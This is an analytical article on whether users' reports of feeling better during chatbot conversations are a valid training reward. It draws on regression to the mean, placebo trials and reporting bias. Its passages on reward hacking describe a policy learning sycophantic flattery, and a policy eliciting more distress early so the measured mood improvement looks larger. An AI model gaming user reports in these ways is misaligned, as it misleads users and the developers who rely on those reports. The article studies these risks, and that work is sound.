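# Are Users' In-Conversation Reports of Improvement a Valid Training Signal?

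## What counts as a report of improvement, and how does it become a reward?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Developers then train these models further on judgements about which responses are good. Paid annotators supply many of these judgements, and users supply others by rating an answer, clicking a reaction or writing that the answer helped. An in-conversation report is anything a user says, rates or clicks, during a conversation or right at its end, that indicates they are better off. Whether such reports show that a model helped, and whether developers should reward a model when users give them, are mostly questions about measurement, and medicine has worked on similar questions for decades.

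Suppose a user writes that she has had a terrible argument with her sister and can't stop shaking. Twenty minutes later she writes "thanks, I feel much better" and leaves. A developer who wants to learn from this exchange has to decide how much evidence her message gives that the replies helped. She could have written the same words because the replies calmed her, because time had passed, or because she was being polite.

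### Kinds of report

Spontaneous statements like hers are rare. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. About 82% of the messages expressed no view of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user turns in 109 conversations by hand and also found little praise. They had one category for praise and four for complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out and correcting it, and asking for something missing. Most of this feedback is about the quality of an answer rather than whether the person is better off. Some of the praise is misleading, because users also thanked models for going along with improper requests.

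Finding the statements is itself a measurement problem. When Liu and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to find feedback in their fully labelled conversations, it found 36% of the feedback turns, and 61% of the turns it flagged were correct. Peng and colleagues got better results with a larger model. They checked 200 messages by hand and found most of its positive and negative labels accurate. Even a perfect detector would not settle how much reward a statement should earn. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which describes training a small model from user reactions, includes a grading guide for this. A language model first judges whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the assistant's result, and only then scores it at 100, 80, 20 or 0. Thanks for the effort rather than the result do not count as clear, and neither do sarcasm, hedging or silence. By that rule, the woman's "thanks"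 earns no reward. "I feel much better" is harder to judge, because it describes her without saying what part the assistant played.

Reactions are easier to collect. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists the signals tried for Meta's character chatbots: a "love" emoji, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback, and whether the user carries on within ten minutes. But most people never click. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models the observed signal as a product, Y = Y\* × T, where Y\* is 1 if the user liked the response and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it. A click appears only when both are 1, so a missing click can come from a dissatisfied user or from a contented one who never clicks. Whether people act on a response they like also depends on the situation. People copy a useful factual answer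 into their notes, but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they enjoyed it. A distressed user who puts down the phone and finally falls asleep leaves no reaction, even if the conversation helped.

Some apps ask users directly for a rating at the end of a chat. Claude Code, the programming tool from Claude's developer Anthropic, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" A rating becomes a reward only if a developer uses it as one, and Anthropic's *Data usage* page says the company cannot use these answers to train its models. The therapy app Youper comes closer to measuring improvement. Its users name their emotion and rate its intensity from 0 to 100% at the start of a conversation, and those who begin with a negative emotion do so again at the end. *Acceptability and Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Therapy for Anxiety and Depression (Youper)* (Mehta,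 Niles and colleagues, 2021) counted a conversation as a success if the user finished with a positive emotion or a less intense negative one, however small the drop. The study had no comparison group.

Developers can also infer improvement from the text when the user doesn't say whether things have improved. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used automated analysis to compare the mood of users' first three messages with that of their last three, on a scale from −1 to +1. Coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations ended slightly more positively than they began. Anthropic claimed no lasting benefit. It also suggested that people tend to start by describing the problem, which sounds negative, and later discuss it in more neutral words, so the score could rise without any change in how they feel.

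Some researchers replace the user. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model on conversations with a simulated user, a second language model with a persona, a problem and a hidden intention. The simulator updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the final score divided by 100 is the reward. Training raised a small model's score on an empathy benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, but the same kind of simulator produced both the reward and the benchmark score, so the gain is mainly evidence that the model learned to raise the simulator's emotion score. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026) tracks two numbers, negative emotion and willingness to engage with or trust the model, because relief and a better relationship do not always go together. Commercial practice is harder to see. Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025) mentions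 training on "signals from the conversation" but does not specify them.

### From report to reward

Developers usually train a chatbot on reports indirectly. They first train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good a response is, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing a response given the conversation so far.

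The standard recipe starts from pairs. A person sees two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and picks one. The reward model assigns each response a number, r, and the gap between the two numbers gives the predicted chance that the person picks y₁:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If y₁ scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that 73% of choices go to y₁, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one), which is large when the reward model gave the rejected response a higher score. Over many thousands of pairs, the procedure adjusts the reward model's parameters to shrink this penalty.

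This formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore concludes that, under suitable assumptions, preference data can show how much better one response is than another, but not how good either is in absolute terms.

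A report of feeling better rarely compares two responses. The woman with the argument read one conversation, and her sentence labels only that conversation. Developers train a reward model on single labels much as they would train a spam filter. The model takes the conversation and the response as input and outputs a probability p that a signal, such as a thumbs up, will occur. The penalty is −log p if the thumbs up came and −log(1 − p) if it didn't. Nie and colleagues trained most of their models of user reactions this way. Peng and colleagues used four ordered levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, on about 186,000 labelled responses, and took the expected level, a number between 1 and 4, as the reward.

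The developer then uses the scores to train the policy. In the simplest method, rejection sampling, the developer generates several responses to a prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one if it clears a threshold, and trains the policy to imitate it. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. No user takes part in this loop. If the reward model has learned to associate a certain warmth or length with reports of improvement, the policy will drift towards it, whether or not it helped users.

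### What a report contains

Suppose the woman had rated her distress at 8 out of 10 when she began and 4 when she stopped. Her reported change is 4 points, which has several ingredients:

Reported change = B + N + D + random error

- B is benefit: the difference the response made to her, compared with what would have happened without it.
- N is the change that would have come anyway. It includes the natural course of the problem and regression to the mean, the tendency of people measured at an extreme moment to be closer to their average at the next measurement.
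- D is reporting bias, the part of the report that reflects politeness, expectation or memory and not her actual state.
- Random error covers slips and momentary whims that push ratings up as often as down.

If her distress would have fallen by 2 points anyway, and politeness took another point off her final rating, the response lowered her distress by 1 point. If her distress would have fallen by 4 anyway and she reported accurately, the response had no effect. The response may even have left her distress 1 point higher than it would otherwise have been (B = −1), if N was 5 and D was 0. We cannot work out three unknowns from one observed number, and a finer rating scale would not help.

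Expectation can act through both B and D. A user who believes the chatbot can help may really grow calmer when it answers, and that relief belongs to B because it would not have come without the response. The same belief may also lead her to give a more favorable rating than her state warrants, which is part of D. We can't tell these two effects apart from the rating alone.

The equation also fits some reports better than others. Youper's two ratings can be subtracted directly. A user who says "I feel much better" has done the subtraction in her head, relying on her memory of how she felt at the start. A thumbs up doesn't record how the user felt before, so treating it as a measure of change requires assuming that satisfied users have improved.

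### Three tests of validity

Validity needs more than one test because a report can be adequate for one purpose and useless for another. A report passes the measurement test if the amount of improvement it reports matches B. It passes the ranking test if, of two responses, the one with the better report also did more good. It passes the training test if the ranking still holds after developers train a policy to get better reports.

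An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these are. It compares three possible replies to the same woman at the same moment, ignoring random error.

| | Helps her plan a call to her sister | Offers general comfort | Offers general comfort and tells her she was entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (benefit) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| N (would have come anyway) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D (reporting bias) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
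| Reported change | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The planning reply and the plain comfort received reports of 6 and 5, but their benefits were only 2 and 1. The reports badly fail the measurement test because they overstate the benefits several times over, yet they still rank the two replies correctly. N is identical for both replies because they went to the same woman on the same night, and in this case D is identical too, so the reports differ only by the difference in B. That is enough for a reward model trained on pairs, which doesn't require the absolute size of the benefit.

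The flattering reply does no more good than plain comfort but gets the best report of the three. Two reports rank two replies correctly when the difference in D either points the same way as the difference in B or is smaller than it. Whether that condition holds depends on which replies are being compared, and training changes those replies. If the original data contain no flattery, the reports may rank every pair correctly and the reward model may look excellent. Training then pushes the policy toward new replies that score higher, and some of them flatter. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not bring the good it was meant to represent. Reward hacking through flattery is called sycophancy. So if the reports rank the original replies correctly, that is only weak evidence that they will rank later ones correctly.

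The ranking test also has a problem. N cancels in the table because all three replies go to one person, but single labels come from different people, and the replies they get depend on what they ask. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask niche questions, get answers full of jargon and happen to like jargon. A reward model trained on their labels may generalize that preference to everyone. Something similar could happen with distress. If people with minor troubles write short messages, get short replies and recover fast, the reward model may learn to favor short replies even if brevity did not help those people recover.

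*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a simulated user to compare several replies at the same point in a conversation. The method scores the simulated user's reaction to each reply as +1, 0 or −1, then rewards each reply relative to the others. Researchers can reset a simulator to that point for each reply, but they can't do that with a person.

### The missing comparison group

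Doctors face the same difficulty whenever a patient reports that a treatment worked. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* (Hartman, 2009) reviews how doctor and patient can both be wrong about this. Often the patient really has improved, but for other reasons. Illnesses can clear up on their own. People seek care when they feel worse than usual and then drift back towards their average. Someone worried enough to see a doctor may also start sleeping and eating better. The doctor's white coat and confident manner can also bring real relief by themselves, through the placebo effect.

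In other cases the patient only seems to have improved. Patients want a treatment to work, especially after spending time and money on it, and they feel they owe something to a kind practitioner. The practitioner expects success and asks follow-up questions that invite a yes, and each yes makes both of them more confident that the treatment worked. A chatbot that ends its reply with "Does that help a little?" sets up a similar exchange.

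Most of this corresponds directly to N and D. The placebo effect, however, falls under B in the equation, because B counts everything the response caused, including the comfort of getting an answer at all. Hartman lists it among the reasons people improve under ineffective treatments because he is interested in the treatment's own direct effect. His article is a short narrative review that doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, so it cannot establish that N and D are large for chatbot users. But it makes a strong case that, without a comparison group, "patients' reports may tell you little about efficacy".

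Medicine handles this problem by assigning treatment at random. Suppose 2,000 distressed users join a trial. Half, chosen at random, get the chatbot at once, the other half wait thirty minutes, and everyone rates their distress at the start and the end. The two groups will be alike on average in how upset they are, how late it is and how fast they usually recover, so N is the same in both apart from sampling error, which shrinks as the groups grow. Subtracting one group's average change from the other's therefore removes N and leaves B plus any difference in D.

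So randomisation isolates B only if reporting bias is equal in the two groups, and here it probably isn't, because the people who waited have no one to feel grateful to. Hartman makes a similar point about medicine: an untreated group controls for natural history and regression to the mean, but only a sham treatment controls for wishful reporting. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a sham is an active control, which offers similar contact and attention but lacks the ingredient under test. This comparison answers a narrower question, because relief that comes from attention alone appears in both groups and cancels out, even though it is a real benefit to the people who feel it.

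A single conversation provides nothing to compare against. B is the difference between how the woman felt after the conversation and how she would have felt without it, and only the first can be observed. Averaging over a million chats removes almost all the random error but leaves N and D unchanged, so the developer gets a precise estimate of something other than B. Companies do run randomised comparisons. Nie and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned users to a new or a current model and compared their engagement over a week. Such a test can show which model has the larger effect on whatever outcome the company recorded, but it can't measure N, because everyone in it has a chatbot.

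## How much would users have improved anyway?

People tend to open a chat about their troubles when they feel worse than usual, so N, the change that would have happened anyway, will often be an improvement. Statistics and clinical trials give some idea of how large that improvement can be.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a large group of people rate their distress from 0 to 10. The ratings average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of them fall between 2 and 6. Some time later the same people rate themselves again. Nobody has helped them, and the group's average and spread have stayed the same. The two sets of ratings have a correlation, r, of 0.6. (At r = 1 everyone would repeat their first rating, and at r = 0 the first rating would be no guide to the second.)

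Each rating combines a lasting part and a temporary part. Some people are more distressed than others in most weeks, and on top of that come the quarrel, the bad night's sleep and the careless tap on the screen. In the simplest model, r is the lasting share of the variation, here 60%. Someone who rates 8 is 4 points above the average, and we should expect about 2.4 of those points to be lasting and 1.6 to be temporary. By the second rating, new temporary influences have replaced the old ones, and they push up as often as down. The best guess for the second rating is therefore 4 + 2.4 = 6.4. In general:

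$$\text{expected later score} = \text{mean} + r \times (\text{first score} - \text{mean})$$

So users who open at 8 "improve" by 1.6 points on average with no help. By the same formula, users who open at 2 drift up to 2.8 on average, so a chatbot that had no effect would appear to harm users who started out cheerful. The group as a whole hasn't changed, and the improvement appears only because we picked out people who started high. *Regression to the mean* (Barnett and colleagues, 2005) notes that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows, and when researchers follow up only people selected by their first score.

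A developer would usually look at everyone above some level of distress, not just at people who rated exactly 8. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the expected fall for that group is

$$c \times \text{SD} \times (1-r), \qquad c=\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}$$

Here a is the distance from the mean to the cut-off in standard deviations, φ(a) is the height of the bell curve there, and 1 − Φ(a) is the share of people beyond it. The ratio φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), called c, is how many standard deviations above the mean those people lie on average. For a cut-off one standard deviation above the mean, which is 6 on this scale, c is about 1.53. The users above it average 7.05 at first and 5.83 later, a fall of about 1.2 points. McDonald, Mazzuca and McCabe (1983), in *How much of the placebo ‘effect’ is really statistical regression?*, mistakenly used the single-score version for everyone above a cut-off,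 which would give a fall of only 0.8 here. Senn (1988) corrected them in a letter under the same title.

The size of the fall depends heavily on r, the correlation between the opening and closing ratings, and r depends on the time between them. The error from a careless tap doesn't carry over to the next rating, even a minute later, but a real bad spell takes time to pass. *Not just spontaneous remission* (Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2026) simulated psychiatric symptoms with a day-to-day correlation of 0.98. At that rate, patients keep on average practically all of the excess over their usual level after twenty minutes, 87% after a week and about 55% after a month. A low mood that has lasted for weeks will barely lift by itself during a chat, whereas anger after a phone call might. If r is 0.9, the user who opens at 8 falls by only 0.4 points. The 1.6-point fall in the example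 therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for a real chat.

Asking users for two ratings before the first reply would help a little. McDonald and colleagues proposed this for trials, using the first measurement to select patients and the second as the starting point. Senn objected that this removes regression to the mean only if the first measurement correlates equally well with the second and with the final one, and measurements closer together usually correlate better. If the first rating had a correlation of 0.8 with the second and 0.6 with the final one, the ratings of users above the cut-off in the example would still fall by 0.6 points after the second rating.

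### People who get no treatment

Trials with an untreated group measure regression to the mean and natural course together, which is convenient because N includes both. Researchers usually express the change in standard deviations so that they can pool trials that use different questionnaires.

*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 trials. People on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations, which would be about 0.7 points on the distress scale above. People who received usual care improved by 0.64 standard deviations, and people in therapy by 1.48. Symptoms fell by at least half in about 16% of people on waiting lists, compared with 39% of those in therapy.

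It is hard to say which figure is closest to N. Usual care can include real treatment, so 0.64 is probably too high. But being on a waiting list may make people improve less, because someone who expects therapy in two months has a reason to put off other changes. Cuijpers and colleagues favour this explanation for the smaller improvement on waiting lists. The gap remained after adjustment for differences between the trials, but was no longer statistically significant after a correction for unpublished results.

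Control groups in trials of digital therapy show similar improvement. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) pooled 107 trials and found an improvement of 0.36 standard deviations within eight weeks, rising to 0.81 between 25 and 48 weeks. Some of these groups received usual care or a substitute activity, which may explain part of the improvement. Tong and colleagues also cite an estimate from *Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (Whiteford and colleagues, 2013) that 53% of untreated cases of clinical depression remit within a year.

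*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) analysed 37 trials that randomly assigned patients to no treatment, a placebo or an active treatment. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations and actively treated ones by 1.01, so about 24% of the improvement under treatment would have happened without it. This share varied a lot by condition. It was 35% for depression, but that figure comes from 42 untreated people, and the margin of error includes no improvement. Untreated patients with insomnia did not improve. Those with acute conditions improved by 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice as much as those with chronic ones. If chats follow the same pattern, users upset about a recent quarrel will improve more on their own than users who have been lonely for years.

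McDonald and colleagues argued that regression accounts for most of what doctors call the placebo effect, because placebo patients improved markedly in older trials but hardly at all (a median of 0.3%) in newer trials designed to limit regression. They also examined 15 blood tests. Among patients with very high first results, the formula predicted a median fall of 10%, and the observed median was 9.5%. Politeness can't explain these falls, because the tests, which included blood phosphorus, didn't rely on patients' reports. The comparison of old and new trials is weaker evidence, since those trials differed in other ways too, and we can infer little from blood tests about the size of regression in moods. Krogsbøll and colleagues found that placebo patients improved more than untreated ones, so regression is probably not the whole explanation.

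These trials all lasted days, weeks or months, whereas a chat lasts minutes. A study by Huhn and colleagues is more relevant to how quickly people can improve. It analysed 8,744 patients of an internet clinic in Stockholm, who rated their symptoms when they referred themselves and again when they first logged on for treatment, typically about seven weeks later. Depression scores fell by 0.38 standard deviations and insomnia scores by 0.58 before any treatment. The passage of time seems to explain only a small part of this improvement, because its association with how long patients waited was very weak. Waiting time accounted for about 19% of the fall in depression and 8% of the fall in insomnia.

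So most of the drop did not depend on how long people waited. Huhn and colleagues could not identify the cause. Patients may exaggerate their symptoms when asking for help, measurement error may have inflated the first scores, or the assessment interview may have brought relief, which would count as a benefit of contact and not as N. Still, their results suggest that N may not be negligible even in a short conversation.

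### High first ratings

Part of the explanation may be that people give unusually high ratings the first time anyone asks. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, tested this with law graduates preparing for the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass to practise. The graduates and their partners reported their moods in a diary. The researchers randomly assigned most couples to start five weeks before the exam and the others to start two weeks before, the day before or a week after. On the same date, they could therefore compare people answering for the first time with people who had been answering for weeks.

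A week after the exam, graduates who were answering for the first time reported more morning anxiety than those who had kept the diary throughout, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. Most of them were on holiday by then, so they probably weren't really that anxious. However, only 34 couples started on that date, and first-time and experienced graduates did not differ in anxiety on the eve of the exam. The effect of answering for the first time was stronger for anxiety and physical symptoms than for feeling energetic.

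Other studies have had mixed results. In *Bias in Self-Reports*, Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people recruited online to start answering questions on one of two consecutive days. On the second day, those just starting rated their anxiety at 2.36 on average on a five-point scale, while those who had also answered the day before averaged 2.02, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations among 1,856 participants. But Anvari and colleagues also mention a diary study of more than 1,200 women that found no such effect. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found none either.

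This matters for apps such as Youper that ask for a rating before and after a conversation. If the first rating is too high, a user whose distress hasn't changed will appear to have improved. That excess counts as reporting bias (D) because her actual state is the same. Unlike gratitude, it doesn't depend on the chatbot's replies, so people who rated themselves twice without any help would show it too. Shrout and Anvari compared ratings given at least a day apart, so their figures may not apply to ratings given twenty minutes apart. A developer could look for the effect by checking whether the same users report larger drops in distress in their first few conversations than in later ones.

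### Mood in conversations with Claude

The same doubts apply to Anthropic's comparison of the mood in users' first three and last three messages. Automated tools searched about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and picked out 131,484 in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or roleplay. The mood analysis excluded roleplay and any conversation with fewer than six user messages. A language model rated the messages on a five-point scale from "very negative" (−1) to "very positive" (+1).

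Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) gives the full distribution of the shifts, which has a single peak near zero. "No change" was the most common result, and positive shifts outweighed negative ones.

N alone could produce this pattern. Users' tendency to start with the problem and turn to more neutral words later, which Anthropic itself pointed out, could also produce it. The labelling rules probably strengthen this second effect, because the model had to ignore the subject and choose "neutral" when a message expressed no clear feeling. If a user begins with "I'm miserable, my sister hates me" and ends with "should I call her before work or after?", her score can rise from negative to neutral while she feels as bad as before. The six-message minimum also removes people who gave up after two replies.

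Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but how reassuring it is depends on how much users would have improved anyway. Suppose users' mood would have risen by 0.2 on this scale without Claude, but rose by only 0.1 with it. The conversations would then have done slight harm, yet the chart would show a slight improvement. The narrow distribution is evidence against frequent, dramatic deterioration in what users write, but it can't distinguish a small benefit from no effect or a small harm.

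A randomised trial with a waiting group, like the one described earlier, could make that distinction. Users should write their opening message and rate their distress before they are randomly assigned to the chatbot or the waiting group, so that everyone in the trial has reached out at the same kind of moment. Random assignment would then also balance any excess in first ratings between the groups. Both groups should rate their distress again at the end, including users who have closed the app. The outcome would have to be a rating, because people who wait write no closing messages. Comparing users who stay with users who leave early could not replace the trial, since some leave because they already feel better and others because the replies annoyed them.

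The comparison group's recovery also depends on what the app tells them. If it promises that the chatbot will be back in twenty minutes, people may wait instead of phoning a friend. They would then recover more slowly than in ordinary life, making the chatbot look more effective than it is. Cuijpers and colleagues describe the same problem with waiting lists. Telling people that the chatbot is unavailable for the evening would avoid this, but a responsible developer couldn't do that to someone in danger.

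### When N cancels in training

In the earlier example of three replies to one woman, N was the same for all three, so it had no influence on which reply got the best report. To put this generally, write x for the user and the conversation so far, and y for the response. The reported improvement is then

$$R(x,y)=B(x,y)+N(x)+D(x,y)+\text{error}$$

N depends on x but not on y, so it drops out of the difference between two reports with the same x, although any difference in reporting bias remains. Subtracting the average reward for a prompt removes N in the same way. If four responses to the same prompt earn 6, 5, 7 and 6, the average is 6 and the training rewards are 0, −1, +1 and 0. If N were 3 points larger, the reports would be 9, 8, 10 and 9, but the training rewards would be the same.

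In one common form of reinforcement learning, N cancels on average even if the developer subtracts nothing. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the reward, in the direction that makes the sampled response more likely. The contribution of N to the average change, summed over all the responses that the policy π might give, is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,N(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=N(x)\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)=0$$

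where ∇ stands for the rate of change as the parameters vary. The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and a bonus that every response receives favours none of them. This requires the current policy to have written the responses that users are reporting on.

N does not cancel when a developer labels single conversations "improved" or "not improved", pools them, and trains a reward model to predict the label. If r = 0.6 on the same distress scale, and a conversation counts as "improved" when the rating falls by at least 1 point, then about 65% of users who open at 8 would be labelled "improved" without any help, compared with 35% of those who open at 5. A reward model can therefore predict the label quite well by recognising distressed openings, without learning anything about good responses.

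Higher scores for responses to very upset users are harmless if the model adds the same amount to the score of every response to a given opening message, and the developer compares only responses to the same prompt. But they do harm if the developer keeps every response above a fixed score, as in some versions of rejection sampling, because responses to very upset users will exceed that score more easily regardless of their quality.

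A worse problem arises when the old policy answered different users in different styles, as it did with the short replies to minor troubles. Suppose 500 users start at 8 and 500 at 5, and neither warm nor plain replies have any effect. The old policy gave warm replies to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

| | Warm replies labelled "improved" | Plain replies labelled "improved" |
|---|---|---|
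| Users who opened at 8 | 65% of 450 | 65% of 50 |
| Users who opened at 5 | 35% of 50 | 35% of 450 |
| All users | 62% of 500 | 38% of 500 |

The styles do equally well within each row of users, but warm replies appear far better in the pooled data. A reward model that could perfectly identify the users who opened at 8 would learn that style makes no difference. Real openings are ambiguous, and a reward model that can't determine how upset a user is will use the reply's warmth as a clue. Training will then push the policy towards warmth for everyone.

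In long conversations, the policy can also influence the starting point. Suppose a developer rewarded the rise in mood from the user's first three messages to the last three. The policy's first two replies would come before the user's second and third messages, so replies that drew out more misery would lower the starting score and leave more room for a rise. Taking the starting rating before the policy's first reply avoids this.

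The developer can also use such a rating to make a partial correction, by predicting each user's closing score with the regression formula and rewarding only the difference from the prediction. If a user opens at 8, is predicted to close at 6.4, and closes at 5, the reward is 1.4 points instead of 3. If the developer fits the formula to chatbot users instead of untreated people, the predictions will include the chatbot's average benefit. The corrected scores then cannot measure the total benefit, but the developer can still use them to compare responses. The correction removes only the improvement that the opening score can predict. For example, a user upset by a quarrel and a user grieving a death may both open at 8, but the first will usually feel better sooner.

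The main practical limit is that each real user reports on only one response. Showing a user two responses side by side reveals which she prefers, but not which would have left her calmer. The developer therefore has to estimate the average reward for her prompt from other people in similar situations or with a model, and some of N remains in the reward as noise. In the running example, users who open at 8 have closing scores that average 6.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. To reliably detect that one style of reply lowers distress by 0.2 points more than another, a developer would need about 1,000 conversations with each, assigned at random. The developer of a popular chatbot can easily collect that many for common problems, but hardly for a rare problem or a single user's needs.

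## How do expectation, politeness and memory change what users report?

An untreated group shows how much people improve without help, but not whether their reports match their actual state. The mismatch between report and state, D, is harder to estimate than N because nobody can directly measure how the woman who argued with her sister really feels. Researchers estimate it indirectly by changing something that should affect only the report, such as a treatment's label or who asks the question, and checking whether the answers change. These experiments have mostly studied expectation, politeness and memory.

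### Placebos against no treatment

An expectancy effect is a change in how people feel, or in what they report, that comes from believing something will help. Medical researchers can estimate it by randomly assigning patients to receive a treatment, a placebo such as a pill with no active ingredient, or nothing. Untreated patients may improve anyway, so researchers subtract their average improvement from that of the placebo patients. The difference estimates the expectancy effect together with any benefit of being looked after. In the trials that Krogsbøll and colleagues pooled, placebo patients improved by 0.20 standard deviations more than untreated ones, about a fifth of the total improvement under active treatment.

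Older estimates were larger because they left out the untreated group. *Placebos in clinical care* criticises Beecher's 1955 review, *The Powerful Placebo*, for treating all the improvement in placebo groups as an effect of the placebo. Even that improvement was sometimes small. In one trial Beecher cited, two of the nine soldiers who took a placebo reported satisfactory pain relief, compared with all nine who took methadone.

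Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2001), in *Is the Placebo Powerless?*, identified 130 trials that randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to no treatment. They counted sham pills, sham physical procedures and conversations as placebos. Their later Cochrane review, *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, had data from 202 trials covering 60 conditions. In that review, placebos beat no treatment by 0.26 standard deviations on graded outcomes reported by patients and by 0.13 on those reported by observers. For pain, the difference was 0.28, which *Contextual effects* converts to about 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, too little for the average patient to notice. On the 0–10 distress scale used earlier, which has a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.26 would be about half a point.

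The gap between 0.26 and 0.13 is not clear evidence of reporting bias, because the two figures come from different outcomes, often in different trials, and their margins of error overlap. On yes-or-no outcomes, placebos reduced the risk of a bad result by about 7% whether patients or observers reported it. Some of the effect also seems to be physical. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* reviewed clinical trials and found that placebos changed some bodily measurements but not others. However, patients who get nothing know it, and disappointment may lead them to report their symptoms as worse than they are, while patients who get a pill and some attention may overstate their improvement. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche found it difficult to distinguish real relief from biased reporting.

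The effects also varied widely around the averages. Four similar acupuncture trials by an overlapping group of researchers found an effect on pain of 0.68, which would be 1.4 points on the distress scale, while three other pain trials found 0.13. Effects were larger when researchers didn't tell patients they might get a placebo. Chatbot users are like those patients, since nobody tells them the help may be a placebo. But most of the 202 trials had methodological weaknesses, and Cochrane rated the risk of bias as low in only 16 of them.

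### Labels and advertisements

For *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald and colleagues (1991) gave commercial tapes with messages too faint to hear consciously to 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem. To separate the effect of what people believed they were getting from the effect of what they got, they switched some of the labels, so that some "memory" tapes contained the self-esteem messages and vice versa. After a month, neither kind of tape had produced the effect its manufacturer claimed, but more than a third of the participants believed they had improved in whichever area was on the label.

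On average, participants also improved in both memory and self-esteem. Greenwald and colleagues called this a placebo effect, but there was no untreated group, so it could just as well be regression to the mean or practice at the tests. Participants' belief that they had improved in a specific area is more informative, because neither regression nor practice would make that belief match the label. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* describes a similar result from Pratkanis and colleagues, whose participants perceived the improvement they had expected although objective measures didn't confirm it.

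Expectation may sometimes change performance as well. Jarrett (2016), in *Are the benefits of brain training no more than a placebo effect?*, describes an experiment in which Foroughi and colleagues recruited 50 people through two advertisements. In the first they claimed that brain training could improve thinking, and in the second they only asked for participants. Everyone took intelligence tests, spent an hour on a memory exercise and took more tests the next day. Only those who had answered the first advertisement improved on the tests, although both groups did equally well on the memory exercise. An hour is too short for the training to have worked, but the groups had also selected themselves, and people who already believed that intelligence can grow may have been more likely to answer the first advertisement.

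Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022), in *Expectation effects in working memory training*, avoided this problem by creating the expectations themselves. They told some participants that training would improve their performance and others that it would worsen it, then used rigged test questions that seemed to confirm the message. Half of each group then did memory training and half answered trivia questions. After several sessions, participants with positive expectations did better on a set of cognitive tests than those with negative ones, whichever activity they had done, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). On a later test, after the researchers had revealed the deception, the effect of expectation was no longer significant, while the effect of memory training remained. Every group received a message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of raising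 expectations from the effect of lowering them.

Expectation can also change what people report without changing how they perform. *Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Psychiatry and Beyond* (Weimer, Enck and colleagues, 2020) summarises an experiment in which Winkler and Hermann gave two groups an inert nasal spray. People who were told that it would sharpen their thinking rated their improvement higher than people who were told the opposite, but performed no better. In another experiment, by Fuhr and Werle, participants' judgements of a treatment followed their real gains on an attention test and not what the researchers had told them about the treatment. They had just taken the test, which may have given them better evidence than the researchers' claims, but a distressed user at the end of a chat has no test result to judge by.

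### Beliefs about an AI system

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, falsely told volunteers that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. In the second of two experiments, each participant tried 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve about 24 with it and 21 without it. They solved about 24 in both conditions (61.2% and 60.8%), but afterwards still rated their performance higher with the AI. Trying the puzzles had made them less optimistic by similar amounts in both conditions, so the difference in their ratings remained.

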